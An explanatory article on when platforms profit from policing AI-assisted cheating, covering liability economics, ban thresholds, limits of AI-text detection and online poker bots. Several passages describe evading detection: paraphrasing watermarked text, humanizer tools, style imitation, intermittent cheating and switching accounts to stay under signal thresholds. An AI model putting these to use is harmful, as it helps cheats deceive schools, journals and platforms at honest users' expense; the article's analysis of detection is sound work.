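# When It Pays Platforms to Police AI-Assisted Cheating: Poker, Chess, Esports, Publishing and Advertising

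## Why a platform would pay to catch cheats

Online platforms depend on rules that their users can break with software. A chess site needs its players to find their own moves, and an advertising network needs its customers to sell what their ads describe. Platforms differ widely in how hard they try to enforce such rules. In March 2026 the chess site Chess.com closed 130,000 accounts for fair-play violations, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began charging suspected fraudsters more for ads instead of banning them, unless it was nearly certain of the fraud, according to internal documents described in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

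A platform is the firm or body that runs the place where users play, publish or advertise, and can exclude them. Policing is the platform's own work to detect and exclude rule-breakers, not the work of police or regulators. AI-enabled advantage is what a user gains by having software do what the platform's rules require the user to do unaided or honestly.

The definition depends on the platform's rules because the same software can have both permitted and prohibited uses. Chess players can study finished games with an engine, a program that calculates the best move in a position, but consulting it during a game is cheating. An advertiser may use a language model to write copy but not to invent a celebrity endorsement. Each platform writes its own rules, so its incentives affect both what counts as cheating and how hard it looks for cheats.

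### The platform's calculation

Suppose that a platform is deciding whether to find and remove one more cheat. In money terms, the decision comes down to five quantities:

Gain from removal = revenue kept + liability avoided − revenue lost − cost of detection − cost of wrongful bans

By removing a cheat, a platform keeps revenue from honest users who would otherwise spend less or leave. This revenue is large if those users notice the cheating, mind it and have somewhere else to go. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) adds that a marketplace that expects buyers to return has a reason to screen its sellers, while one that relies on single purchases may not. Sometimes the pressure comes from advertisers instead of users. A family video site, for example, has reason to remove harmful material because its advertisers do not want their brands shown beside it.

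But a platform that removes a cheat loses whatever the cheat was paying. A cheating chess player probably pays about as much as an honest one, whereas a fraudulent advertiser can be a very large customer. The loss is greater if the rule-breaker also attracts business. Lefouili and Madio give the example of a counterfeit branded shoe that buyers know is fake but want because it is cheap. The platform earns its fee on each sale, the buyer is content, and only the brand owner loses.

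Detection takes staff and computing, and its cost climbs steeply as a platform tries to catch the last few cheats. In the formal model in *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025), the platform chooses the probability of catching a harmful participant, and the cost rises ever faster as that probability approaches one. Even a well-motivated platform therefore leaves some cheats in place. Better detection helps little if it also wrongly flags honest users (false positives), because each of them takes their payments elsewhere, and some appeal or complain in public.

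Liability, the remaining term, is the fines and damages a platform would owe for leaving the cheat alone. It is often small, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms in the United States from liability for content their users create, and platforms in the European Union can generally avoid liability for illegal content they don't know about.

Removing a cheat can make or lose a platform money, depending on whether the revenue at stake comes mostly from the cheat or from others. Suppose a game site spends $10 on detecting a cheat and removes him. It loses the $20 he was worth but keeps three honest players, worth $20 each, who would otherwise have quit, so it gains $30. Now suppose an ad platform spends the same $10 to detect and remove a scammer. It keeps $100 of other revenue but loses the $1,000 the scammer spends on ads, so it loses $910.

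The example leaves out wrongful bans. If the game site also banned one honest $20 player for every cheat, its gain would shrink to $10. If it banned two, it would lose $10 and would do better to leave the cheats alone.

It also leaves out the victims. Suppose the scammer does $5,000 of harm to people outside its deal with the platform. Economists call this an externality, a cost that decision-makers have no financial reason to count because it falls on other people. Removing the scammer pays only if the platform bears at least $910 of that harm, or about 18%. A court could order the platform to pay that share. Full compensation would also work if victims won about 18 times in 100. If the law required full compensation but reached only one case in ten, the platform would still make more money by keeping this scammer.

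"Outsiders" can include a platform's own users. People who see scam ads on a social network have accounts there, but they pay nothing for the service and may well stay after a scammer has robbed them. Hua and Spier treat them as bystanders because joining means accepting whatever ads the network's customers show them, without approving each one.

### Whether reputation and competition suffice

According to one long-standing view, self-interest is usually enough to make platforms police their sellers. Lefouili and Madio explain that a platform has a collective reputation. If too many of its sellers offer fakes, buyers leave, and honest sellers then have less reason to stay. The platform therefore regulates its own space through return policies, ratings and reviews. Lefouili and Madio also cite a broader argument about ordinary products, made by Polinsky and Shavell in 2010. Where customers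 can judge the risk, unsafe sellers lose business even without liability, which may add little except legal costs and higher prices.

This view has shaped the law. According to Spier and Van Loo's *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), American courts and legislators gave platforms immunity because they feared that liability would chill innovation and assumed that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors voluntarily. In a white paper, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes Section 230 as a departure from the normal rule, under which an intermediary can be held liable for harm that it could have avoided more cheaply than anyone else, but also credits the immunity with real benefits.

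Spier and Van Loo reject the market-incentives argument because platforms make money from bad actors and automated monitoring has made it feasible to prevent much of the harm. Lefouili and Madio argue that market incentives fall short because a platform has reason to protect anyone it might gain or lose as a user, but not a brand owner who sells elsewhere or a person who never joins but whom its users abuse. Even its own users have little influence over it if they cannot credibly threaten to leave. To leave a dominant social network, a user has to persuade friends to move too, and most will not manage it.

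Reputation doesn't always push a platform towards stricter screening, even when buyers are the ones harmed. Lefouili and Madio discuss a result by Ben Casner in which a marketplace can profit from letting in some low-quality sellers. Buyers must then search longer, which weakens competition among sellers, and the platform gains if this effect outweighs the fall in what buyers will pay. By contrast, Hua and Spier find that platforms competing hard for users may spend more on catching bad actors than the harm justifies.

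Most of the disagreement is about facts, namely whether the victims are paying customers and whether they can leave. If both are true, the optimists are probably right, and the game site in the example will police itself. Otherwise, it is hard to see what would make the ad platform act except a cost imposed from outside.

### When liability helps and when it overshoots

Hua and Spier model what happens when the law imposes that cost. Firms pay a platform a set price for each interaction with its users. Some firms are safe and some are harmful. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction, but do so much damage that society would be better off without them. The platform can keep them out by raising its price or by auditing, which here means spending money to detect and block them.

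In an invented example, an interaction with a harmful advertiser is worth $40 to that advertiser and has a 50% chance of causing a $100 loss. An interaction with an honest advertiser is worth $30 to that advertiser and has a 10% chance of causing the same loss. Victims can recover nothing from the advertisers, who are what economists call "judgment proof" because they have no assets or have disappeared. The platform charges $30 per interaction, the most that honest advertisers will pay.

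Each harmful interaction now costs society $10, because the expected loss of $50 exceeds the $40 benefit, but it earns the platform $30. Without liability, the platform doesn't audit, however little auditing costs. It starts only when it must pay more than $60 of each $100 loss, because below that level a harmful customer is still profitable. If it must pay $80, it expects to lose $10 on each harmful interaction, the same as society, so it audits the right amount. If it must pay the full $100, it expects to lose $20 and audits too much.

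That overshoot depends on including the harmful advertiser's $10 surplus (the $40 benefit less the $30 price) in social welfare, as the model does, while the platform ignores it. Counting that surplus is reasonable for a seller of somewhat risky batteries, but much less so for outright fraud. Anyone who gives the fraudster's surplus no weight should, on these numbers, want the platform to bear the full $100.

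The problem is smaller if harmful advertisers can pay for some of the damage. Once they bear more than $25 of each $100 loss, access to users is worth less to them than to honest advertisers, so a high price drives out only the harmful ones. The platform may still prefer to charge less and have more customers. If a fifth of its advertisers are harmful, it switches to the high price on its own once they bear about $38 of each $100. Hua and Spier conclude that there is no need to hold the platform liable when wrongdoers can pay for all the damage.

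In their model, a platform cannot charge a detected bad actor more than other customers. They note that if it could, it would capture more of the bad actor's gains and have a stronger reason to keep that customer, so heavier liability would be needed to offset the temptation. Meta charges suspected fraudsters higher prices, which is close to this case.

The case for making a platform liable is weaker when users agree to each transaction. A buyer who fears a faulty product offers less for it, which leaves the seller less to pay in fees, so the platform bears part of the harm. If buyers take all of the harm into account and can see how hard the platform works at screening, liability is unnecessary. If they take nearly all of it into account, the platform may already audit too much, and liability can make that worse. Liability is useful when much of the harm falls on others or when users can't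 see the platform's effort. Players can leave a game site, as buyers can leave a marketplace, but they can't see inside its detection system. That may be one reason Chess.com publishes how many accounts it closes.

Forcing a platform to screen harder can hurt the innovators the rule is meant to protect. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) studies a marketplace where imitators sell undisguised, sometimes illegal copies of new products. Removing a copy raises the innovator's profit per customer, but it also deprives buyers of a cheap alternative, so fewer of them visit. If buyers respond strongly, innovators lose more from having fewer customers than they gain from facing less competition, so they develop fewer products. Everyone is then worse off, including the platform and the imitators. If buyers come regardless, more screening encourages innovation.

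This warning applies only where honest customers like what the rule-breakers offer, and chess players seldom like facing an engine. Another of the model's results carries over more easily. Jeon and colleagues consider famous brands that sell only through their own shops while copies of their goods circulate on the marketplace. The owners of these brands are outsiders in the same sense as the scam victim. Under fairly mild assumptions, the more loyal a brand's own customers are, the less reason the platform has to remove the copies.

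Wrongful removals and exclusions make it harder to decide how much liability to impose. Lefouili and Madio warn that a platform facing large damages for what it leaves up, and almost none for what it wrongly takes down, will remove lawful material to be safe. Hua and Spier reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that false positives can call for more liability, because a platform that loses revenue on every wrongful exclusion will audit too little. Which effect dominates probably depends on how much the wrongly excluded user was worth to the platform, which has far more reason to be careful with a big advertiser than with someone who posts for free. Strict rules may also entrench large platforms, which have the money to comply and years of user data to train their detection systems on.

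If a platform must pay for harm however careful it has been, the penalty has to equal the harm done to society to produce the right level of effort, according to *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021). Such a penalty is workable when the content itself is the injury. With disinformation, individuals commit the eventual harm and the causal link to the platform is loose, so the platform can plausibly deny responsibility. A scam ad falls between these cases because the loss is a sum of money, but the victim may have dealt with the fraudster for weeks after leaving the site.

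*Audited Auctions* (2026) proposes charging the advertisers themselves. Bidders for ad space would face audits and pay penalties based on the harm they do to others, so those expecting a heavy penalty would bid less or stay away. No central authority would have to estimate the welfare effects of every ad. The design still has to handle limited auditing capacity and errors in audits, and it needs a way to collect from advertisers who disappear before the audit ends.

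## What decides whether detection can keep up

Cheats are usually a small minority, which makes even an accurate test risky to act on. Suppose 0.5% of a platform's 100,000 users cheat, and its test catches 95% of cheats but wrongly flags 1% of honest users. The test catches 475 of the 500 cheats but also flags 995 of the 99,500 honest users, so only 32% of the people it flags are guilty.

A better catch rate would barely help. If the test caught all 500 cheats, the guilty share would rise to 33%. Reducing false positives does far more:

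| False-positive rate | Honest users flagged | Cheats flagged | Share of flagged users who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 995 | 475 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 498 | 475 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 475 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 475 | 98% |

The result also depends on the base rate, the share of users who cheat. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays come from AI, 95% of its flags are right, but if only 1% do, the share falls to about 16%. A platform therefore can't judge how far to trust a flag from the vendor's accuracy figure alone. Policing also gets harder as it succeeds. If the platform above cut cheating to 0.1% of users and kept the same test, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be right.

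### When to ban

Let p be the probability that a flagged user is cheating, W the cost of a wrongful ban and M the cost of leaving a cheat in place. A ban has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. The ban is cheaper when

p > W / (W + M)

The ban threshold is how certain a platform must be that someone is cheating before it bans them. It depends on how much harm a wrongful ban does compared with a missed cheater. If they do equal harm, the platform should ban anyone who is more likely than not to be cheating. If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm, the platform should wait until it is 90% certain. Meta reportedly used a 95% threshold for suspected scam advertisers, which makes sense only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as a missed scammer.

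The game site in the earlier example loses $20 when it bans an honest player. A cheat who stays costs it $40, because three honest players, together worth $60, leave while the cheat keeps paying $20. Banning a flagged player therefore makes financial sense only if the probability that they are cheating is above 20/60, or 33%. That probability is just under 33% for the test with a 1% false-positive rate and well above it for the test with a 0.1% rate.

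For the ad platform, M is negative. The platform earns $900 more by keeping the scammer than by removing him, so a ban is unprofitable even if the platform is certain of his guilt. If it had to bear the victims' $5,000 loss, M would be $4,100, and the threshold would be about 20%, assuming that an honest advertiser is also worth $1,000. Two people can therefore agree on the evidence against an advertiser but disagree about the ban because they count different costs.

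W can leave people out too. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how a prospective client dismissed a sample from Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, after several detectors flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it all herself, and she has since changed her writing style. The client could look for another ghostwriter, so it had little reason to consider the harm to her.

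In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest that whoever uses a detector should first set a "policy cap", a maximum error rate that does not depend on the detector. Of the tools they tested, only the commercial detector Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. Such a cap is easy to check, but it does not account for the base rate, so when cheaters are rare, a 0.5% rate still leaves half of the flagged users innocent, as the table shows.

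A platform can also choose a milder response than a ban. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position-paper track to be substantially human-written. It ran the submissions through Pangram, which splits a paper into passages and reports the share it classes as AI-generated. The organisers rejected 77 papers outright for scoring at least 90%. They rejected another 101 with lower scores because of additional evidence, such as an author's failure to declare any AI use. For 123 papers that scored between 80% and 90%, they asked the authors for earlier drafts showing that the ideas were their own.

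Both refinements fit the formula. Additional evidence raises p, and a request for drafts harms an honest author much less than a rejection does, so a lower p is enough to justify it. The arrangement works only if honest authors keep their drafts.

### How evidence builds up

A platform that watches someone play many games can be far more certain than one test allows. Suppose that cheating raises a player's results by d standard deviations a game, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the swings that luck causes. In chess, the result might be how closely the player's moves match an engine's. After n games the cheat's total advantage is n × d. Luck also adds up, but good and bad luck partly cancel, so its typical size grows only with the square root of n. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of the signal:

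Signal = d × √n

At d = 0.3, the average cheat's signal reaches 4 after about 178 games, so half of the cheats would still fall short at that point. About one honest player in 32,000 exceeds 4 by luck, so the platform would wrongly flag about three of 99,500 honest users. Catching 95% of the cheats takes about 350 games, after which more than 99% of flagged users are guilty.

This calculation generously assumes that the platform knows how well the player performs honestly and tests each player only once. Someone who improves quickly can look like a cheat. Checking after every game creates many more chances for a false alarm due to luck, so the platform has to demand a stronger signal.

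Cheats can also delay detection by cheating less often. Someone who cheats in one game out of ten has an average advantage of only 0.03 standard deviations, so reaching a signal of 4 takes about 17,800 games, or nearly five years at ten games a day. By then the player will have cheated in 1,780 games, compared with 178 for someone who cheats in every game. Cheating less often therefore lets a player cheat in more games before being detected, unless the platform can guess which games are worth cheating in. If the player uses software only when money is at stake, a test confined to those games needs just 178 of them.

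### When there is only one text

A journal or teacher usually has to judge a single piece of writing. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a hidden person or machine and tries to tell which it is. The interrogator can always ask another question, while a detector has only the text it is given.

In 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived an upper limit on how well any detector can do this. Their formula uses two measures:

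- Total variation distance (TV) describes how different two sources of text are. For any set of texts, compare the probability that AI produces a text in the set with the probability that a human does. TV is the largest gap that any set gives. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes how well a detector ranks texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5.

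The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The texts a detector flags form a set, so by the definition of TV, the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates gives the formula. If TV is 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.68, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

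Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, and their estimates did fall for successively larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model. They also showed that a cheat could easily evade detection by paraphrasing. They used other software to repeatedly paraphrase text carrying a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of this text that the detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%.

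Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is much less severe when a detector has several texts from the same source. If the distance (TV) between two sources is above zero, the distance between collections of independent samples from them approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples the number, as in the games example. This helps with a social media account that has hundreds of posts, which is their example, but it helps less with a journal that receives one paper from an author. A longer paper contains more evidence, but its sentences are not independent samples.

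The newest results are much better than the 2023 argument implied. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 human-written documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One co-author works at Pangram, but Gemini's nearly identical score makes the result easier to believe.

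A detector's catch rate can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV, so these figures imply that TV was at least about 0.97 for the texts tested. The formula still holds, but ordinary AI prose has not become hard to tell from human prose. Detection has also become cheaper. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate.

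Detectors do worse when someone tries to fool them. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors. All three caught nearly every text that a model wrote from a basic prompt. When the model imitated a particular author's style after seeing five passages of their work, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the texts, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing.

Specialised tools hide AI text more thoroughly. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model rewrite 642 abstracts of academic papers and ran the results through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that disguises machine-written text. Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, flagged fewer than 4% of the disguised versions. The study used an older Pangram than Desai and colleagues did, and it did not check whether the abstracts still made scientific sense.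 One detector's failure also doesn't prove that TV is small, since a later version may detect the disguise, but a cheat only has to evade the version in use when they submit.

Human writing also varies, and an average can hide a group whose writing a detector often wrongly flags. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same mathematics to such groups. Suppose one student in ten writes in a style very close to AI's, at a TV of 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI texts must then wrongly flag at least 75% of that group, or 7.5% of all students.

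How often this happens depends a lot on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined academic texts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. Some detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them, while others flagged nearly all. The worst detectors relied on how predictable each word was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Good detectors have probably solved much of this problem, but a platform that picks a bad one could ban most of its non-native writers.

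Text written partly by AI remains difficult even for good detectors. When Karr and colleagues asked a model only to improve the prose of an existing abstract, the two detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. Whether those flags are errors depends on the rules, since some journals and universities allow such editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among essays that GPTZero labelled "AI", but including "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts raised the false-positive rate about tenfold. A rule against any use of AI is therefore harder to enforce fairly than a rule against submitting entirely machine-written text.

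### Banned users who come back

A correct ban achieves little if the cheat can open another account. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* as a repeated game between randomly paired strangers. If both cooperate, each earns 1. A player who betrays a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. When names are permanent, other players can punish a betrayal in the next round, so cooperating is the better strategy. But a player who can get a new name for free can betray a partner and return as an apparent newcomer.

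Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with bad treatment until they have earned a reputation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does much better once a few players are malicious or make mistakes. Because cheats can change names, honest newcomers are treated badly too. A platform might, for example, keep all new accounts out of high-stakes games.

An entry fee avoids this mistreatment, but it shuts out people who would gain little from joining or can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick also proposed identifiers that each person can obtain only once for a given community. These would not reveal the person's name to other users, but someone would have to check that nobody got two.

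For a ban to deter, the expected gain before it must be less than the cost of a new account:

Gain per cheated game × cheated games before the ban < cost of a new account

Suppose that cheating is worth 10 cents a game and the platform bans someone who cheats in every game after 178 games. He gains $17.80 before the ban, so he is deterred if a new account costs $20 but not if it is free. Someone who cheats in one game out of ten gains $178 before the ban, so a $20 account no longer deters him. A banned cheat also loses whatever he had in the old account, such as a rating, purchased items or a cash balance that the platform confiscates, and this adds to the deterrent. An identity check can make a banned account harder to replace without charging honest users much, although it takes away their anonymity.

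When accounts are cheap, a cheat can also leave the evidence against him behind by opening a new one. If he has an advantage of 0.3 and switches accounts every 100 games, the signal on each account never exceeds about 3. To catch him, the platform has to link the accounts through something harder to change, such as a device or a bank card. A platform that sells accounts may have little incentive to do this, because it makes a sale each time a banned cheat returns.

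### Telling a stable race from a lost one

No platform will catch every cheat, but detection is keeping up if cheating stays at a level that honest users tolerate. It has fallen behind if cheating grows faster than detection or honest users leave. A platform can't tell which is happening from the number of bans alone, because bans rise both when detection improves and when cheating spreads.

Prevalence, the share of users who cheat, is more informative. A platform can estimate it from the share of users that a test flags, if it knows the test's error rates:

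Prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In the opening example, the test flags 1.47% of users. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by 94% gives the true prevalence of 0.5%. When cheating is rare, this estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the real rate were 1.4% instead of 1%, the same 1.47% would imply a prevalence below 0.1%.

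The NeurIPS position-paper track shows a worrying trend. The share of papers with a Pangram score of at least 90% rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026, despite the new rule. False positives can't explain the rise, because none of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, scored even 50%. The exact share is less certain, since the 2026 figure fell to 12.7% when the organisers divided the papers into passages of about 100 words instead of 250 to 350. This was partly because Pangram misses more AI text in short passages.

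The price of cheating is another sign of whether detection is keeping up, and it is easy to observe in competitive video games because sellers advertise their software. A rising price, including the cost of replacement accounts, suggests that detection is making cheats harder to supply. But growing demand also raises prices, so a rise is encouraging only if cheating is not becoming more common.

Time to detection affects deterrence because it determines how much a cheat gains before a ban. A platform should measure it in cheated games as well as days, since days alone don't distinguish a patient cheat from one who plays rarely. Records of past bans make detection look faster than it is because they leave out everyone the platform never caught. The platform can get a fairer estimate by running test accounts that cheat on purpose and measuring how long they last.

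Departures of honest users are the sign most closely tied to a platform's revenue. People leave for many reasons, so it is useful to compare departure rates between users who recently met a cheat and similar users who did not. This comparison still misses people who leave because they have only heard that cheating is common. Where victims can't easily leave, as on a dominant social network, departures may stay low while cheating spreads, so the prevalence of cheating is the better guide.

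## Online poker

Players on a poker site bet against one another, not against the site, which deals the cards, holds the money and takes a share of the bets. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards, called hole cards, and can combine them with up to five shared cards dealt face up. Players bet in rounds as the shared cards appear, and anyone who won't match a bet gives up the hand, or folds. The bets form a pot, which goes to the best hand or to the last player who hasn't folded.

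Poker sites take a share of each pot or tournament entry fee, called the rake. At a rake of 5%, the winner of a $40 pot receives $38. Kit Chellel's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (Bloomberg, 2024) puts the sites' revenue at about $3 billion a year and players' bets at $100 billion or more, so the sites keep roughly 3% of the money bet.

### What software can do at the table

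A solver is a program that finds a way to play a poker hand that no opponent can exploit. Poker players call this "game theory optimal" (GTO) play, and PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026) stresses that being unexploitable is the whole idea. In rock-paper-scissors, the unexploitable strategy is to choose among the three options at random, with equal probability. A solver's strategy is often a mixture too, such as raising with a certain hand 70% of the time and calling (matching the bet) otherwise.

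Players can study finished hands with a solver, much as chess players study with an engine. Real-time assistance is software that advises a player during a hand, and the major sites forbid it. A poker bot makes the decisions and places the bets itself, and it can play at dozens of tables without tiring.

Real-time assistance became a prominent issue in September 2020, according to Card Player's *New World Series Of Poker Ownership Could Ban Online Cheats*. Former roommates of a German professional alleged that he played on one computer while running solvers on another. Some sellers now advertise such tools openly. A paid Reddit ad from January 2025 promoted an app's "Real Time Assistance" with the line "AI is changing poker forever", according to *GTOHero Ltd*, a ruling by the UK's advertising regulator, the ASA.

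In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat a team of leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet up to all their chips. Two years later Pluribus, a program from the same researchers, beat five professionals at a six-player table, as Card Player's *Man vs. Machine* recounts.

Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours of computing (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). Superhuman play is now part of a commercial study product. *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, by Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), describes their company's program, GTO Wizard AI, which computes its strategy as the hand unfolds and can handle tournaments and tables with several players. It beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a compulsory bet used as the unit for measuring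 stakes. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, though against human opponents.

General-purpose chatbots are weaker, but they have improved quickly. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI with no tools. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) then gave some models expert help. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, looks up relevant advice in a library written by experienced players, and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions, from which the model picks one. The system uses no solver during play and needs no special training.

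| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| A program that never calls or bets | −64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −5.7 |

The help works partly by preventing elementary mistakes. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but described its hand as having no pair. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread its cards about 2% of the time, often by confusing hands of one suit with hands of two.

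A model that loses to a superhuman program might still beat hobbyists. In early 2026, cost and speed were probably larger obstacles than skill. GPT-5.3's 5,000 hands cost $1,041 and took 446 hours, or about 21 cents and more than five minutes a hand. A strong professional makes only about 5 cents a hand at a table with a $1 big blind. Cheaper models played faster but worse. Newer ones have probably narrowed the gap, but specialised poker programs remain the more practical way to cheat, and they play better than any human.

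### Whose money pays a bot's rake

A site collects the same rake whoever wins a pot, so it might seem to have no reason to mind a bot. A bot that plays all day even looks like an excellent customer, because it pays rake on thousands of hands. To see why it may not be one, it helps to follow the money in and out of the site. Some players put in more than they take out, and others take out more than they put in. Leaving aside money still sitting in accounts,

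Net deposits by losing players = rake + net withdrawals by winning players

The operator of a winning bot withdraws more than he deposits, so the rake he pays comes from other players' deposits, which the site could have raked anyway.

Suppose hobbyists deposit $1,000 and eventually lose it all. Without bots, the site collects $600 of this as rake and skilled human players withdraw $400. With bots, the site collects $450, bot operators withdraw $350, and skilled humans withdraw $200. The site is $150 worse off, even though the bots paid rake on every pot they won.

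Bots reduce the site's rake because they take money off the tables sooner. At a rake of 5%, the site collects $600 of $1,000 in deposits if the average dollar passes through about 18 pots before someone withdraws it. If bots win the money and their operators withdraw it after 12 pots, the site collects about $450.

A poker site that bans a winning bot gives up very little in the long run, unlike the ad platform in the earlier example, because the money the bot would have won from hobbyists stays at the tables and generates more rake. Poker sites therefore have an unusually good reason to police themselves. But an honest professional who wins as fast as a bot and withdraws as much costs the site just as much, so the site's interest is in protecting its depositors, and it has reason to enforce fairness only when doing so protects them.

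They coincide with "seat scripting", in which software automatically picks seats to gain an advantage. The site CoinPoker believes people use it solely to prey on weaker players. Card Player reported that in October 2025 the site announced it had permanently banned several accounts for seat scripting.

The site loses more if hobbyists notice the bots and leave. If deposits fell from $1,000 to $800, the site's 45% share would be $360. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) quotes Chellel's warning that without hobbyists' money, the professionals would make no profit, the sites would collect no rake and "the game's economy would collapse".

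Sites can also have a financial reason to let bots in. People who log on and find empty tables don't play, and many sites have too few customers to keep games running at every hour. Bots can keep a game going until humans arrive. In the example, bots would pay for themselves if they raised deposits by a third, from $1,000 to $1,333, because 45% of $1,333 is $600. A large site with busy tables is unlikely to gain that much, but a new site with almost no players might.

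Bots can also raise rake in the short run without attracting any deposits, because the more hands the site deals, the sooner some of the money already in players' accounts becomes rake. The site loses revenue later, when the bots' operators have withdrawn the rest of that money and the hobbyists haven't returned. An owner who needs good figures this quarter, or who doesn't expect to be in business next year, may accept that trade.

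### How sites find bots and real-time assistance

A player's winnings are poor evidence of cheating because luck affects them so much. Suppose a bot wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and luck gives its results a standard deviation of 100 big blinds over the same number of hands. Its advantage is then only 0.05 standard deviations per 100 hands. To reach a signal of 4, the level used in the earlier chess calculation, the site would need 640,000 hands, or nearly two years of play at 1,000 hands a day. Provost and colleagues use a statistical adjustment that removes much of the luck and needs only about a tenth as many hands, but 64,000 hands is still a lot to let a suspected bot play.

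Sites therefore examine decisions as well as results. After a hand, the site knows every player's hole cards, so it can compare what each player did with what a solver would have done. One good decision means little, but a player who stays very close to the solver across thousands of difficult decisions is suspicious. The comparison can also make honest professionals look suspicious, because they spend years studying solvers in order to play like them.

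For that reason, sites look for other evidence too. *Man vs. Machine* describes systems that learn from the records of confirmed cheats and legitimate players. They detect reaction times too quick for a human and bet sizes that are too consistent, and they can spot groups of accounts that work together. Device data can connect accounts that claim to belong to different people. Other players also report suspected cheats, and staff review the evidence before a ban to guard against false positives.

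In March 2025 GGPoker, one of the largest sites, announced that it had consulted GTO Wizard, whose solver many professionals study with, and blocked 31 accounts for breaking its terms of service. The magazine Card Player inferred that the accounts had used real-time assistance.

A poker site has records of who played each hand and when, and a solver company has records of which situations its customers looked up and when. If someone looks up an unusual situation while it is in progress at a table, it is probably not a coincidence. GTO Wizard had offered players a version of this check since September 2023, letting them ask whether anyone had looked up a particular hand during the period of suspected cheating.

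This evidence avoids much of the false-positive problem, because an honest player who has memorised the solver's answers makes no suspicious queries. It is available only where the solver company keeps records and cooperates. GTO Wizard has a commercial reason to do so, since its business depends on poker sites treating solvers as a legitimate way to study, but a company that sells real-time assistance has a reason not to.

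GGPoker's owner, NSUS Group, can also punish cheats away from the website, because in August 2024 it agreed to buy the World Series of Poker, poker's best-known live tournament series, for $500 million. Fedor Holz, a professional who represents GGPoker, said the players behind the 31 accounts would be barred from the World Series, although its officials declined to comment. GGPoker has also set up a council with several poker tours to keep a shared blacklist of cheats, according to Card Player's *GGPoker, Poker Tours Team Up To Create ‘Industry Blacklist’ For Cheaters*. Such bans are a serious threat to a professional's reputation and career, but they do little to a bot's operator, who doesn't need to play live.

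### Who gets the money back

Poker sites hold their customers' money, so they can take a cheat's balance as well as close the account. PokerStars was already doing this more than a decade ago, according to Stop Predatory Gambling's *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (2012), a reposted newspaper report. Ali Imsirovic, a professional who admitted in 2023 to playing under multiple accounts, said GGPoker had seized $320,000 from him.

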